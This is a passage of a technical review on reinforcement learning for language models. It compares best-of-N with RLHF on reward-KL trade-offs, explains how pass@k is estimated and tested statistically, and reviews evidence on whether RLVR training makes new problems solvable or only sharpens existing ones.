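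The Sokoban experiment fails this test. Under pure absorption with any M of 1 or more, the trained model would have solved at least as many puzzles in 128 attempts as the starting checkpoint did. It solved far fewer, so training must have lowered the success rate on some puzzles.

### RLHF and best-of-N on the reward-KL curve

Researchers often compare RLHF with best-of-N by plotting the gain in reward against the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, on the assumption that a policy that stays close to the checkpoint is more likely to keep its other abilities. By this standard, a method is efficient if it increases reward a lot with little KL divergence.

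Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the comparison with GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning then optimised the smaller models' scores, and the large model measured the true gain R. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

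$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall as the smaller model's errors take over. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-N's grows with log N. But Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare how much the two methods had optimised, because training can add divergence by changing answers in ways that don't affect the reward, such as making some phrases more common. The methods looked more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model, though reinforcement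 learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

This warning also applies to the equivalent N. By the KL formula, a trained model 10 nats from its starting checkpoint would be equivalent to about 60,000 samples, even if most of that distance did not improve the reward. The equivalent N should come from scores or win rates instead.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated the highest win rate against the starting checkpoint that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. Assuming no ties, best-of-N is less than one percentage point below this maximum. The gap is widest at N = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the ideal policy about 67.6%. No form of RLHF can therefore have a meaningfully higher win rate than best-of-N at the same KL divergence, though RLHF has the practical advantage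 of needing only one answer.

Experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model also showed a weakness of the measure. Some models trained with DPO or a similar method had win rates comparable to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-N, but their answers were nearly twice as long as before training. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this change well, even though any reader would notice it.

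The methods are even more closely connected for *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N answers at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, so answers with higher rewards are more likely to be picked. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, proved that as N grows, the distribution of the picked answer converges to the ideal RLHF policy with the same λ. In a large enough sample, each answer appears about in proportion to its probability under the starting checkpoint, so weighting the sample by $e^{r/\lambda}$ gives the same product as the RLHF formula.

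The proof requires bounded rewards and a sufficiently large N. If rewards run from 0 to 1, N must be roughly $e^{2/\lambda}$, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. That is about 55 for λ = 0.5 but about 485 million for λ = 0.1, so the equivalence is mostly theoretical unless the KL penalty is strong.

Ordinary best-of-N has a different limit. For fixed λ, soft best-of-N keeps some variety however many answers it draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, showed that with rewards from 0 to 1, its KL divergence can't exceed

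$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

which is always below 1/λ. For λ = 0.5, that means less than 2 nats. Ordinary best-of-N always takes the top answer, so with more draws it moves closer and closer to the single highest-scoring answer the model can give. It can still be nearly ideal for its own KL divergence at each N, because a larger N corresponds to a weaker penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the existing proofs of this for large N also depend on bounded rewards and regularity conditions.

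These results concern the ideal RLHF policy, which a real training run may not reach. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They showed that the ideal gain in average reward equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the starting checkpoint and the ideal policy. They could estimate this gain without training because the ideal policy only reweights the starting checkpoint's answers. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough, and they used 10,000.

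They then compared this limit with best-of-N, for N up to 10,000, and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N stayed on or close to the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at every KL divergence tested, even though the researchers searched extensively for good training settings and reported the best run.

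The normal example also shows why best-of-N comes so close to the limit. With standard normal scores, the limit is $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, the same as the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derived.

| | KL divergence | Average gain from best-of-N | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| N = 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| N = 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 3.44 |

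Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the PPO and GRPO results as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two tasks and two small models. The training runs did move much further from the starting checkpoint than their reward gains required. But the comparison measured only reward and KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether the extra movement did any harm. Testing for harm would require measuring the abilities that the KL penalty is meant to protect in a trained model and a best-of-N system with the same average reward.

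## Reading success curves for right-or-wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers usually compare two models by plotting pass@k against k. They have to estimate each curve from a limited number of answers to a limited number of problems, and several disputes about training depend on how they make these estimates.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded answers

Drawing exactly k answers to each problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number, n, and work out how often a random group of k of them would include a right one. If c of the n answers are right, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate for the problem is therefore

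$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. With hundreds of answers the binomial coefficients become enormous, so software multiplies small factors instead. The code in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, uses one factor for each right answer. In this example the product is (1 − 3/9)(1 − 3/10) = 7/15, and subtracting it from 1 again gives 53.3%.

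The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true pass@k on average. Any k answers are independent draws, so the chance that all of them are wrong is $(1-p)^k$, where p is the problem's true success rate. Averaging over every possible group of k answers gives the same expected value, even though the groups overlap.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average, because underestimating p raises the predicted chance of failure by more than overestimating p lowers it. In the example, this estimate is $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%. For a problem with a true success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 65.1%, but the estimate averages 49.4% from 10 answers and 63.4% from 100. Two identical models would therefore seem 14 points apart on average if one had written 10 answers and the other 100. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n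 was more than five times k.

The formula also assumes that the n answers are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of unit tests as n. A program that passes 8 of 10 tests is one failed attempt, but counting each test as an answer would give it a pass@3 of 100%, because any three of the 10 tests include at least one that it passed.

### An average over problems

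A benchmark's curve is the average of its problems' curves, and it can differ greatly from the curve of a single problem with the average success rate. The three example problems that Chen and colleagues printed have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so their average pass@1 is 35.8%. A single problem with that success rate would almost certainly be solved within 20 attempts. The average pass@20 for the three problems is only 69.0%, because the hardest one has less than a 10% chance of being solved in 20 attempts.

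Pass@1 is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. A model with a pass@1 of 50% can have a pass@10 anywhere from 50% to 99.9%, depending on how its successes are spread across the problems.

At a budget of k attempts, the curve depends mostly on problems with per-attempt success rates near 1/k. A problem at exactly 1/k has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The model almost always solves much easier problems within k attempts and almost never solves much harder ones. The part of the curve from 16 to 64 attempts therefore mainly reflects problems with success rates between about 1.6% and 6%.

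### A crossover worked through

Suppose the starting checkpoint has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test with one sample. After training, the model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@k is $0.6(1-0.1^k)$, compared with $1-0.95^k$ before training.

| Attempts | Starting checkpoint | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 60.0% |
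| 17 | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 60.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model's success rate is more than ten times the starting checkpoint's, but it barely rises after two attempts. The starting checkpoint overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts.

A histogram of right answers per problem shows much more clearly why the curves cross. With 100 problems and 64 attempts at each, the expected histograms are roughly as follows.

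| Right answers out of 64 | Problems, starting checkpoint | Problems, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 1–3 | 56 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 36 | 0 |
| 7–15 | 4 | 0 |
| 16–49 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 0 | 60 |

The trained model's problems fall into two groups, and its curve stays flat because its success rate is zero on the 40 problems in one group. The starting checkpoint has the same true success rate on every problem, so the differences between problems in the table are due to chance. The four problems with no right answers are no harder for it than the four with seven or more.

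Histograms also give an upper limit on how often two curves can cross. At each success rate, the two models can be compared by the share of problems that fall below it. Yang proves that the pass@k curves can't cross more times than the order of these two shares changes as the success rate rises. In the example, the trained model has the larger share below any rate up to 5%, and the starting checkpoint has the larger share from there up to 90%. The order changes once, so the starting checkpoint stays ahead after it overtakes the trained model.

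### When no attempt succeeds

A model that fails 64 times out of 64 may still be able to solve the problem. The highest success rate that would produce 64 failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{64} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/64} \approx 4.6\%$$

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate per attempt is about 3/n when n is large. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. A claim that a model "can't solve" a problem should therefore give the number of attempts, along with the prompt and decoding settings.

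The bound applies to a single problem chosen in advance. If researchers test 100 problems and then pick out those with no successes, some may have true success rates above the bound. In the histogram above, the starting checkpoint's four failures have a true success rate of 5%.

Extrapolating from a small number of attempts to a much larger one is also risky. If a model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, it has a 77% chance of getting no right answer in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem on 0.001% of attempts, that chance is 99.7%. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second. Yang fitted statistical models to the results of 256 attempts and used them to predict how five trained models would compare with their starting checkpoint at 4,096. The predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five, and their 90% intervals were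 about six points wide, roughly ten times the real differences.

### Testing whether a crossover is real

Both models should answer the same problems. For each problem, researchers subtract the starting checkpoint's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, and then they average the differences. This average estimates the training effect T(k), and plotting it at every budget k gives the *paired difference curve*. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of problems, since an unusually hard set lowers both models' scores.

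Researchers can estimate the curve's margin of error with a *bootstrap*. They draw a new set of problems at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the curve using all of both models' answers to each problem drawn. They repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting curves shows how much the original depends on which problems happened to be on the test.

Resampling individual answers instead would make the results look far too precise. In the toy example, the trained model gives 6,400 answers to 100 problems. Treating these as independent observations gives a standard error of 0.6 points for pass@1. The correct standard error is 4.4 points, because another set of 100 problems might contain 55 or 65 that the model can solve, and answering the same problems more often doesn't reduce that variation.

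For the same reason, adding problems usually helps more than adding answers per problem. Yang simulated two versions of a comparison, each with about a million answers in total. With 4,000 problems and 128 answers per problem from each model, the test had an 88% chance of detecting that the trained model fell behind. With 1,000 problems and 512 answers per problem from each model, the chance was 49%.

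Researchers who check 128 sampling budgets (values of k) with separate 95% intervals also have to allow for an interval falling below zero by chance. The standard *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. This is much too strict here, because pass@40 and pass@41 come from the same answers and are almost identical.

Yang instead calculates a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. In each simulated repetition, each problem gets one random weight for all budgets, so neighbouring points move together as they do in the real data. The largest deviation anywhere on the curve, measured in standard errors, then determines the band's width. In one simulated comparison where the trained model did fall behind, a one-sided test based on the same idea detected the shortfall 22% of the time, compared with 11% for a Bonferroni correction.

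A crossover counts as established only if the whole band is above zero at one budget and below zero at a larger one. The curve for DeepScaleR-1.5B on 1,060 competition problems meets this criterion.

| Attempts | Training effect, points | 95% band for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.6 | +6.6 to +8.6 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +0.1 to +2.0 |
| 24 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +0.9 |
| 61 | −1.2 | −2.5 to −0.01 |
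| 128 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 |

The estimated curve first drops below zero at 22 attempts, but the band puts the true crossover between 11 and 61. Reporting "a crossover at k = 22" would imply far more precision than even this large experiment allows.

None of this accounts for luck in training. Training the same starting checkpoint again with a different random seed produces a different model, and the differences can be large, as they were in the five Sokoban runs. A result from a single published checkpoint therefore applies only to that checkpoint, and a claim about a training method needs several runs. When researchers resample problems, they can keep each problem's answers from every run together, and they should report how much the runs differ.

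### Which published crossovers hold up

Yang applied these tests to nine public RLVR models on the same 1,000 maths problems, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Six of the nine estimated curves crossed, but only one crossover, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, met the band criterion. Its band fell below zero from 114 attempts onwards, by less than a tenth of a point.

Even that result was no longer statistically significant after Yang corrected for testing several models. Yang used the *Holm correction*, which requires the smallest p-value in a family of tests to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The Qwen2.5 model was one of four in its family, so the threshold was 0.0125, but its p-value was 0.017. Yue and colleagues had used all four models as evidence that RLVR mainly sharpens what a model can already do.

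The original crossovers may still be real, but the evidence for most of them is too weak to tell. For ProRL-1.5B under the 16,000-token limit, Yang estimated that the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size in the data. Detecting the loss alone with 80% reliability would have taken about 8,000 problems.

The results were clearer on the 1,060 competition problems, which Yang checked for overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens also greatly reduced truncation.

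| Trained model | Training effect at 1 attempt | At 128 attempts | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Established, between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Established, between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | None up to 128 attempts |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | In the estimated curve only |

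Both models with an established crossover have 1.5 billion parameters, and both without one have 7 billion. But the models also differ in training data and method, so four models aren't enough to show that size is the reason.

Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to compare training methods directly. Four used versions of GRPO, and one learned by imitating worked solutions. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO models fell behind the starting checkpoint after roughly 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. The imitation-trained model was 24 problems ahead of the checkpoint at 4,096.

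The imitation-trained model's lead is well supported, since its band stayed above zero at every budget. The evidence against GRPO is weaker. Only one of its four crossovers met the band criterion, and at 4,096 attempts the bands for all four models included zero. The training runs were also short, with 100 updates for GRPO and 132 for imitation.

### Problems that start out equal and end up different

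Problems with the same success rate before training, p, can have different success rates after training, q. In the toy example, every problem starts at 5%, but some end at 90% and others at zero. A common explanation of crossovers does not fit this example, because it treats q as a function of p, with training making problems above some level of difficulty harder and those below it easier.

Yang found that real models break it too. The starting checkpoint for ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

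Luck can't explain such a large difference. When Yang split the trained model's answers into two halves, it had solved the first problem 53 times out of 64 in one half and 52 in the other, and had never solved the second. Yang then checked whole tests the same way by fitting a curve to the before-and-after rates and measuring how far each problem was from it. A problem that was well above the curve in one half of the answers was usually well above it in the other, which wouldn't happen if the deviations were only noise. The result held in all 20 sets of data, including some from code problems.

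The two AIME problems may not have been equally hard before training. A count of 14 out of 128 is compatible with true rates from about 6% to 18%, so a single, very steep function of p might still explain their different values of q. Yang calculated that, for ProRL, q would have to rise at least 5.9 times as fast as p somewhere, while the steepest part of the fitted curve rises 2.8 times as fast. The required steepness also increased as Yang used more of the starting checkpoint's answers. If a single function were responsible, more precise estimates of p would have explained more of the differences in q.

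Yang therefore describes the effect of training as a *Markov kernel*, which assigns each p a probability distribution over values of q. The spread in q reflects differences between problems, not chance variation between training runs.

Pass@k depends on how success rates vary across problems, which an average hides. ProRL's average success rate on the two AIME problems is 41%. If it solved each of them 41% of the time, it would be almost certain to solve both within 128 attempts, but it solved only one. A statistical model that assumes a single function therefore tends to predict crossovers too early. For ProRL, it predicted a crossover at 11 attempts, but the estimated curve crossed at 25.

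Within 128 attempts per competition problem, the starting checkpoint solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR didn't, and DeepScaleR solved 12 that the starting checkpoint didn't. The difference of 21 problems accounts for DeepScaleR's two-point loss at 128 attempts. Yang attributes the crossover to the 33 "locked" problems, about 3% of the total, and reports that it disappears when they are removed. But removing every problem that only the starting checkpoint solved guarantees that DeepScaleR will be level or ahead at 128 attempts, so this check adds little.

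Chance probably also explains some of the locked problems. The starting checkpoint solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and ProRL never solved 44% of them. If all 27 had a true success rate of 1 in 128 and training had changed nothing, about 37% would still have shown no success in a new set of 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59%, which is further from what chance would produce, but 27 problems is a very small sample.

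The trained models' wrong answers are better evidence. On the locked competition problems, 51% to 58% of their attempts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on unlocked problems of similar difficulty. Yang also gave ProRL 4,352 attempts at each of 22 problems that had been locked under the 16,000-token limit. It never solved 13 of them, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate for each of those is about 0.07%. Training does seem to have made the model settle on a wrong answer to some problems it could once solve.

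### Right answers that are all alike

Pass@k depends only on how often the model answers each problem correctly. A model that only ever tries to solve an equation by factorising and a model that uses three different methods have the same pass@k if they are right equally often. The difference matters to someone who wants several distinct proofs, or who wants to choose the simplest of several working programs.

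Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tested whether this blind spot matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school-level maths problems from GSM8K in three ways: GRPO, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a KL penalty. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes eight answers to each problem and learns to imitate the shortest right one. They ran each method three times and tested the resulting models with 32 attempts at each of 100 new GSM8K problems.

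| | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy, nats | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

In every run, GRPO made answers less varied and rejection sampling made them more varied. The methods differed clearly on pass@1 but not on pass@8 or pass@32, where the confidence intervals still allow a difference of two or three points.

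The count of distinct answers is a poor measure of useful variety. Each GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so a less accurate model tends to give more distinct answers by making more mistakes. Rath and colleagues therefore also compared variety among the right solutions alone, measured as the share of three-word sequences that weren't repeats. This share was 15% lower for GRPO than for rejection sampling, and 14% lower after they cut the solutions to equal length. A logging error limited this check to two of the three runs. The check also compares the trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either method changed the variety of right solutions from the starting checkpoint.

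Scores close to 100% leave little room for differences, so Rath and colleagues repeated the test on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO scored higher than rejection sampling with one or two attempts, but with four or more the difference was no longer statistically clear.

Neither method significantly improved on the starting checkpoint on these problems at any budget. Rejection sampling was significantly worse than the checkpoint with one, two and four attempts, by about 3 to 3.5 points. GRPO's estimated loss grew from 0.7 points at one attempt to 3.7 at 16, but its confidence intervals always included zero. GRPO therefore led rejection sampling because it lost less relative to the checkpoint. On easier problems, GRPO did improve pass@1, by about five points on GSM8K and three on the easiest MATH-500 problems.

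The experiment is small, with one starting checkpoint of 1.5 billion parameters, 187 training steps and 100 problems in each of the main tests. The paper was accepted at a non-archival NeurIPS 2026 workshop. Its results don't establish that GRPO generally reduces variety, and it cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two larger models. The argument about pass@k follows from the formula, though, so it doesn't depend on scale. Researchers who care about variety have to measure it separately. Rath and colleagues mention one option, UCC@k, which groups right answers by similarity and credits a model for each group it reaches.

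## Whether training makes new problems solvable

Reinforcement learning taught game-playing programs strategies that no human had shown them, and many researchers expected RLVR to do the same for reasoning in language models. In 2025, Yue's team reported evidence against this, finding that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Several teams have since compared models before and after training in similar ways, and some report that training made new problems solvable. The teams disagree largely because they trained different models, used different tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts.

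### What models gain and lose

Yue and colleagues tested publicly released RLVR models built on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On all six maths benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting checkpoints overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting checkpoint led by about 9 points at 128 attempts, which is roughly 24 of the benchmark's 272 questions. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME scores, began nearly 30 points ahead and were still overtaken. Results on code and image tasks followed the same pattern, although the starting checkpoints for those tasks had already been instruction-tuned.

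A nine-point gap is at the high end. Yang retested the Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 maths problems, and at 128 attempts the models with 7 billion or more parameters trailed their starting checkpoints only slightly.

An average also hides how many problems only one of the two models solves. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting checkpoint did. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each maths question and between 1,024 and 16,384 at each of the others, which covered puzzles, science, factual questions and code.

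| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, though both are small compared with the number of questions that both models solve. If training had left every success rate unchanged, a rare success would be equally likely from either model. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would then occur about a third of the time, so the Phi-4 result is weak evidence of a loss. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 23 would occur only about 1% of the time.

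The effect of ProRL training varies by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised the one-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting checkpoint and the trained model both reached 100%. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised the one-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting checkpoint reached 40% and the trained model reached 30%.

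Lucky guesses also become more likely when a model gets very many attempts. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the starting checkpoint solved 28 of 30 problems and ProRL solved 25. But random guessing would almost certainly hit each answer in that many attempts, so the three-problem gap may mean only that the starting checkpoint's wrong answers are more varied.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, using RLVR on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it as training went on. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Poor transfer to new problems can't explain the fall, because the model was tested on the problems it was trained on.

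Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave each checkpoint 256 attempts per question. On the 675 questions of OlympiadBench, the model after 30 steps solved 13 that it had missed before training, but missed 22 that it had solved. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61, and coverage had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. They report that coverage rose temporarily on AIME 2025 and Minerva, but the net gain was at most one question on each, which may well be noise.

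These runs were fairly short. In 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning runs, and argued that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. ProRL adds a KL penalty to GRPO and periodically resets the penalty's reference model, so the policy can keep changing without drifting too far at once. *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, gives a more modest account of the method.

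ProRL made some problems solvable that its starting checkpoint could not solve. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, version 1 stayed ahead of the starting checkpoint up to the largest number of samples tested. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of version 2's successes outside maths, compared with 0.7% in maths. This partly supports the argument that reinforcement learning helps a model solve new problems in areas where the starting checkpoint is weak. But outside maths, version 2 also failed to solve 113 questions that the starting checkpoint had solved, nearly three times the 39 it gained. Version 2 gained 12 more questions overall than version 1 but also lost 12 more, so both had a net loss of 127.

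We don't yet know whether longer training alone can turn sharpening into expansion, because ProRL differs from the shorter recipes in several ways at once.

### Why reinforcement learning rarely reaches unsolved problems

RLVR trains a model on answers that the model produces. Because GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, a group of entirely wrong answers contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such groups "zero-advantage groups" in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

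With eight answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in only 7.7% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, this falls to 0.8%. The hardest problems therefore have almost no influence on training. Updates for easier problems change the same weights and may make right answers to the hardest problems even rarer.

If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer rises from 7.7% with 8 answers to 27.5% with 32, so larger groups should help. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting checkpoint still overtook the trained model at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. They tried only one penalty strength, so this is weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

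The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and compared them by the *sampling-efficiency gap*:

$$\Delta_{SE} = A_0(256) - A_1(1)$$

On 821 held-out problems, the gap between the starting checkpoint's score with 256 attempts and the trained model's score with one ranged from 42.6 points for the best algorithm, RLOO, to 43.9 for GRPO. RLVR therefore left much room for improvement even in sharpening. A model that learned to solve on its first attempt everything the starting checkpoint could solve in 256 would score more than 40 points higher than these trained models, without solving any problem the checkpoint could not solve.

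The 256-attempt score is probably too high a ceiling to reach, because it includes lucky guesses and problems solved in only one attempt. The gap also shrinks by the same amount whether a trained model becomes more reliable on old problems (sharpening) or starts to solve new ones (expansion), so we can't use it to tell the two apart.

### Learning from someone else's solutions

In *distillation*, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, so it can learn from right answers it would never have produced itself. Yue and colleagues compared two models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with RLVR and one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the starting checkpoint's at every k tested, while the RLVR model's fell below it at large k. But the distilled model had learned to write long chains of reasoning, so some of its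 lead at equal k may come from using more tokens.

Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset by supervised fine-tuning and by DAPO. The starting checkpoint solved 63.2% of Minerva questions within 256 attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.0% | 66.9% | 28 | 18 |
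| DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% | 12 | 34 |

Reinforcement learning was better for a user who takes one answer, but imitation fine-tuning was better if the user can check 256. Across six maths benchmarks, imitation fine-tuning never reduced coverage at 256 attempts, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it on four.

Imitation doesn't always widen the range of problems a model can solve, though, and the variety of the solutions it imitates seems to matter a great deal. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on about 23 solutions per problem had better pass@8 and pass@32 than one trained with reinforcement learning. With one solution per problem, the two methods performed about equally well. The fine-tuned search agent that lost coverage in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues had imitated just 200 expert search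 histories. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting checkpoint and 45 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning.

Cai and colleagues combine the two approaches. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A teacher then writes solutions to ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that are slightly too hard for it. The model learns to imitate these solutions so that some of its later attempts at such problems succeed and GRPO can reinforce them. Three rounds of this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

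The teacher supplied the missing solutions, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone lets a model solve new problems. Before training, the DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters solved only 78.2% of MATH-500 and 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a much smaller DeepSeek model reached 99.2% and 83.3% with the same number of attempts. Something in the larger model's test conditions, perhaps the prompt or the length limit, probably held it back, and part of the gain may come from learning to cope with that.

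The paper's totals are also inconsistent with each other. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training, but the problem-by-problem count gives 86. The counts for two of the other four models don't match their scores either. The 9.8-point gain is best treated as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

### The stage at which reinforcement learning begins

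Most developers apply reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so an effect of the combination can look like an effect of reinforcement learning alone. To separate the two effects, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to some checkpoints directly and to others after fine-tuning.

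Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, narrows a model's range of answers.

Pass@32 can rise without new abilities. If training raised the success rate on every problem from 2% to 18%, pass@32 would rise from 48% to 99.8%, even though the starting checkpoint could already solve every problem. Bansal and colleagues call any rise in pass@k at large k "expansion", and their largest k is 32. In the comparisons by Yue's team, the starting checkpoints often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

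The results for the earliest checkpoints also leave out training runs that failed to improve. The prompts included eight worked examples for the pretrained checkpoints and none for the trained models. This choice is fair because eight examples worked best for the checkpoints, but it means the score difference isn't purely an effect of training.

Skipping fine-tuning isn't enough to avoid sharpening, either. Yue and colleagues' maths comparisons used models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the curves still crossed. A likelier explanation is that a weak starting checkpoint has fewer rare successes to lose and more problems left to gain. Wu and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and Bansal's team based the architecture of their own model on OLMo 2's. With 256 attempts, Wu's model gained 83 maths questions and lost 104. It gained far more than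 any of the larger models, and its net loss is small enough to be chance.

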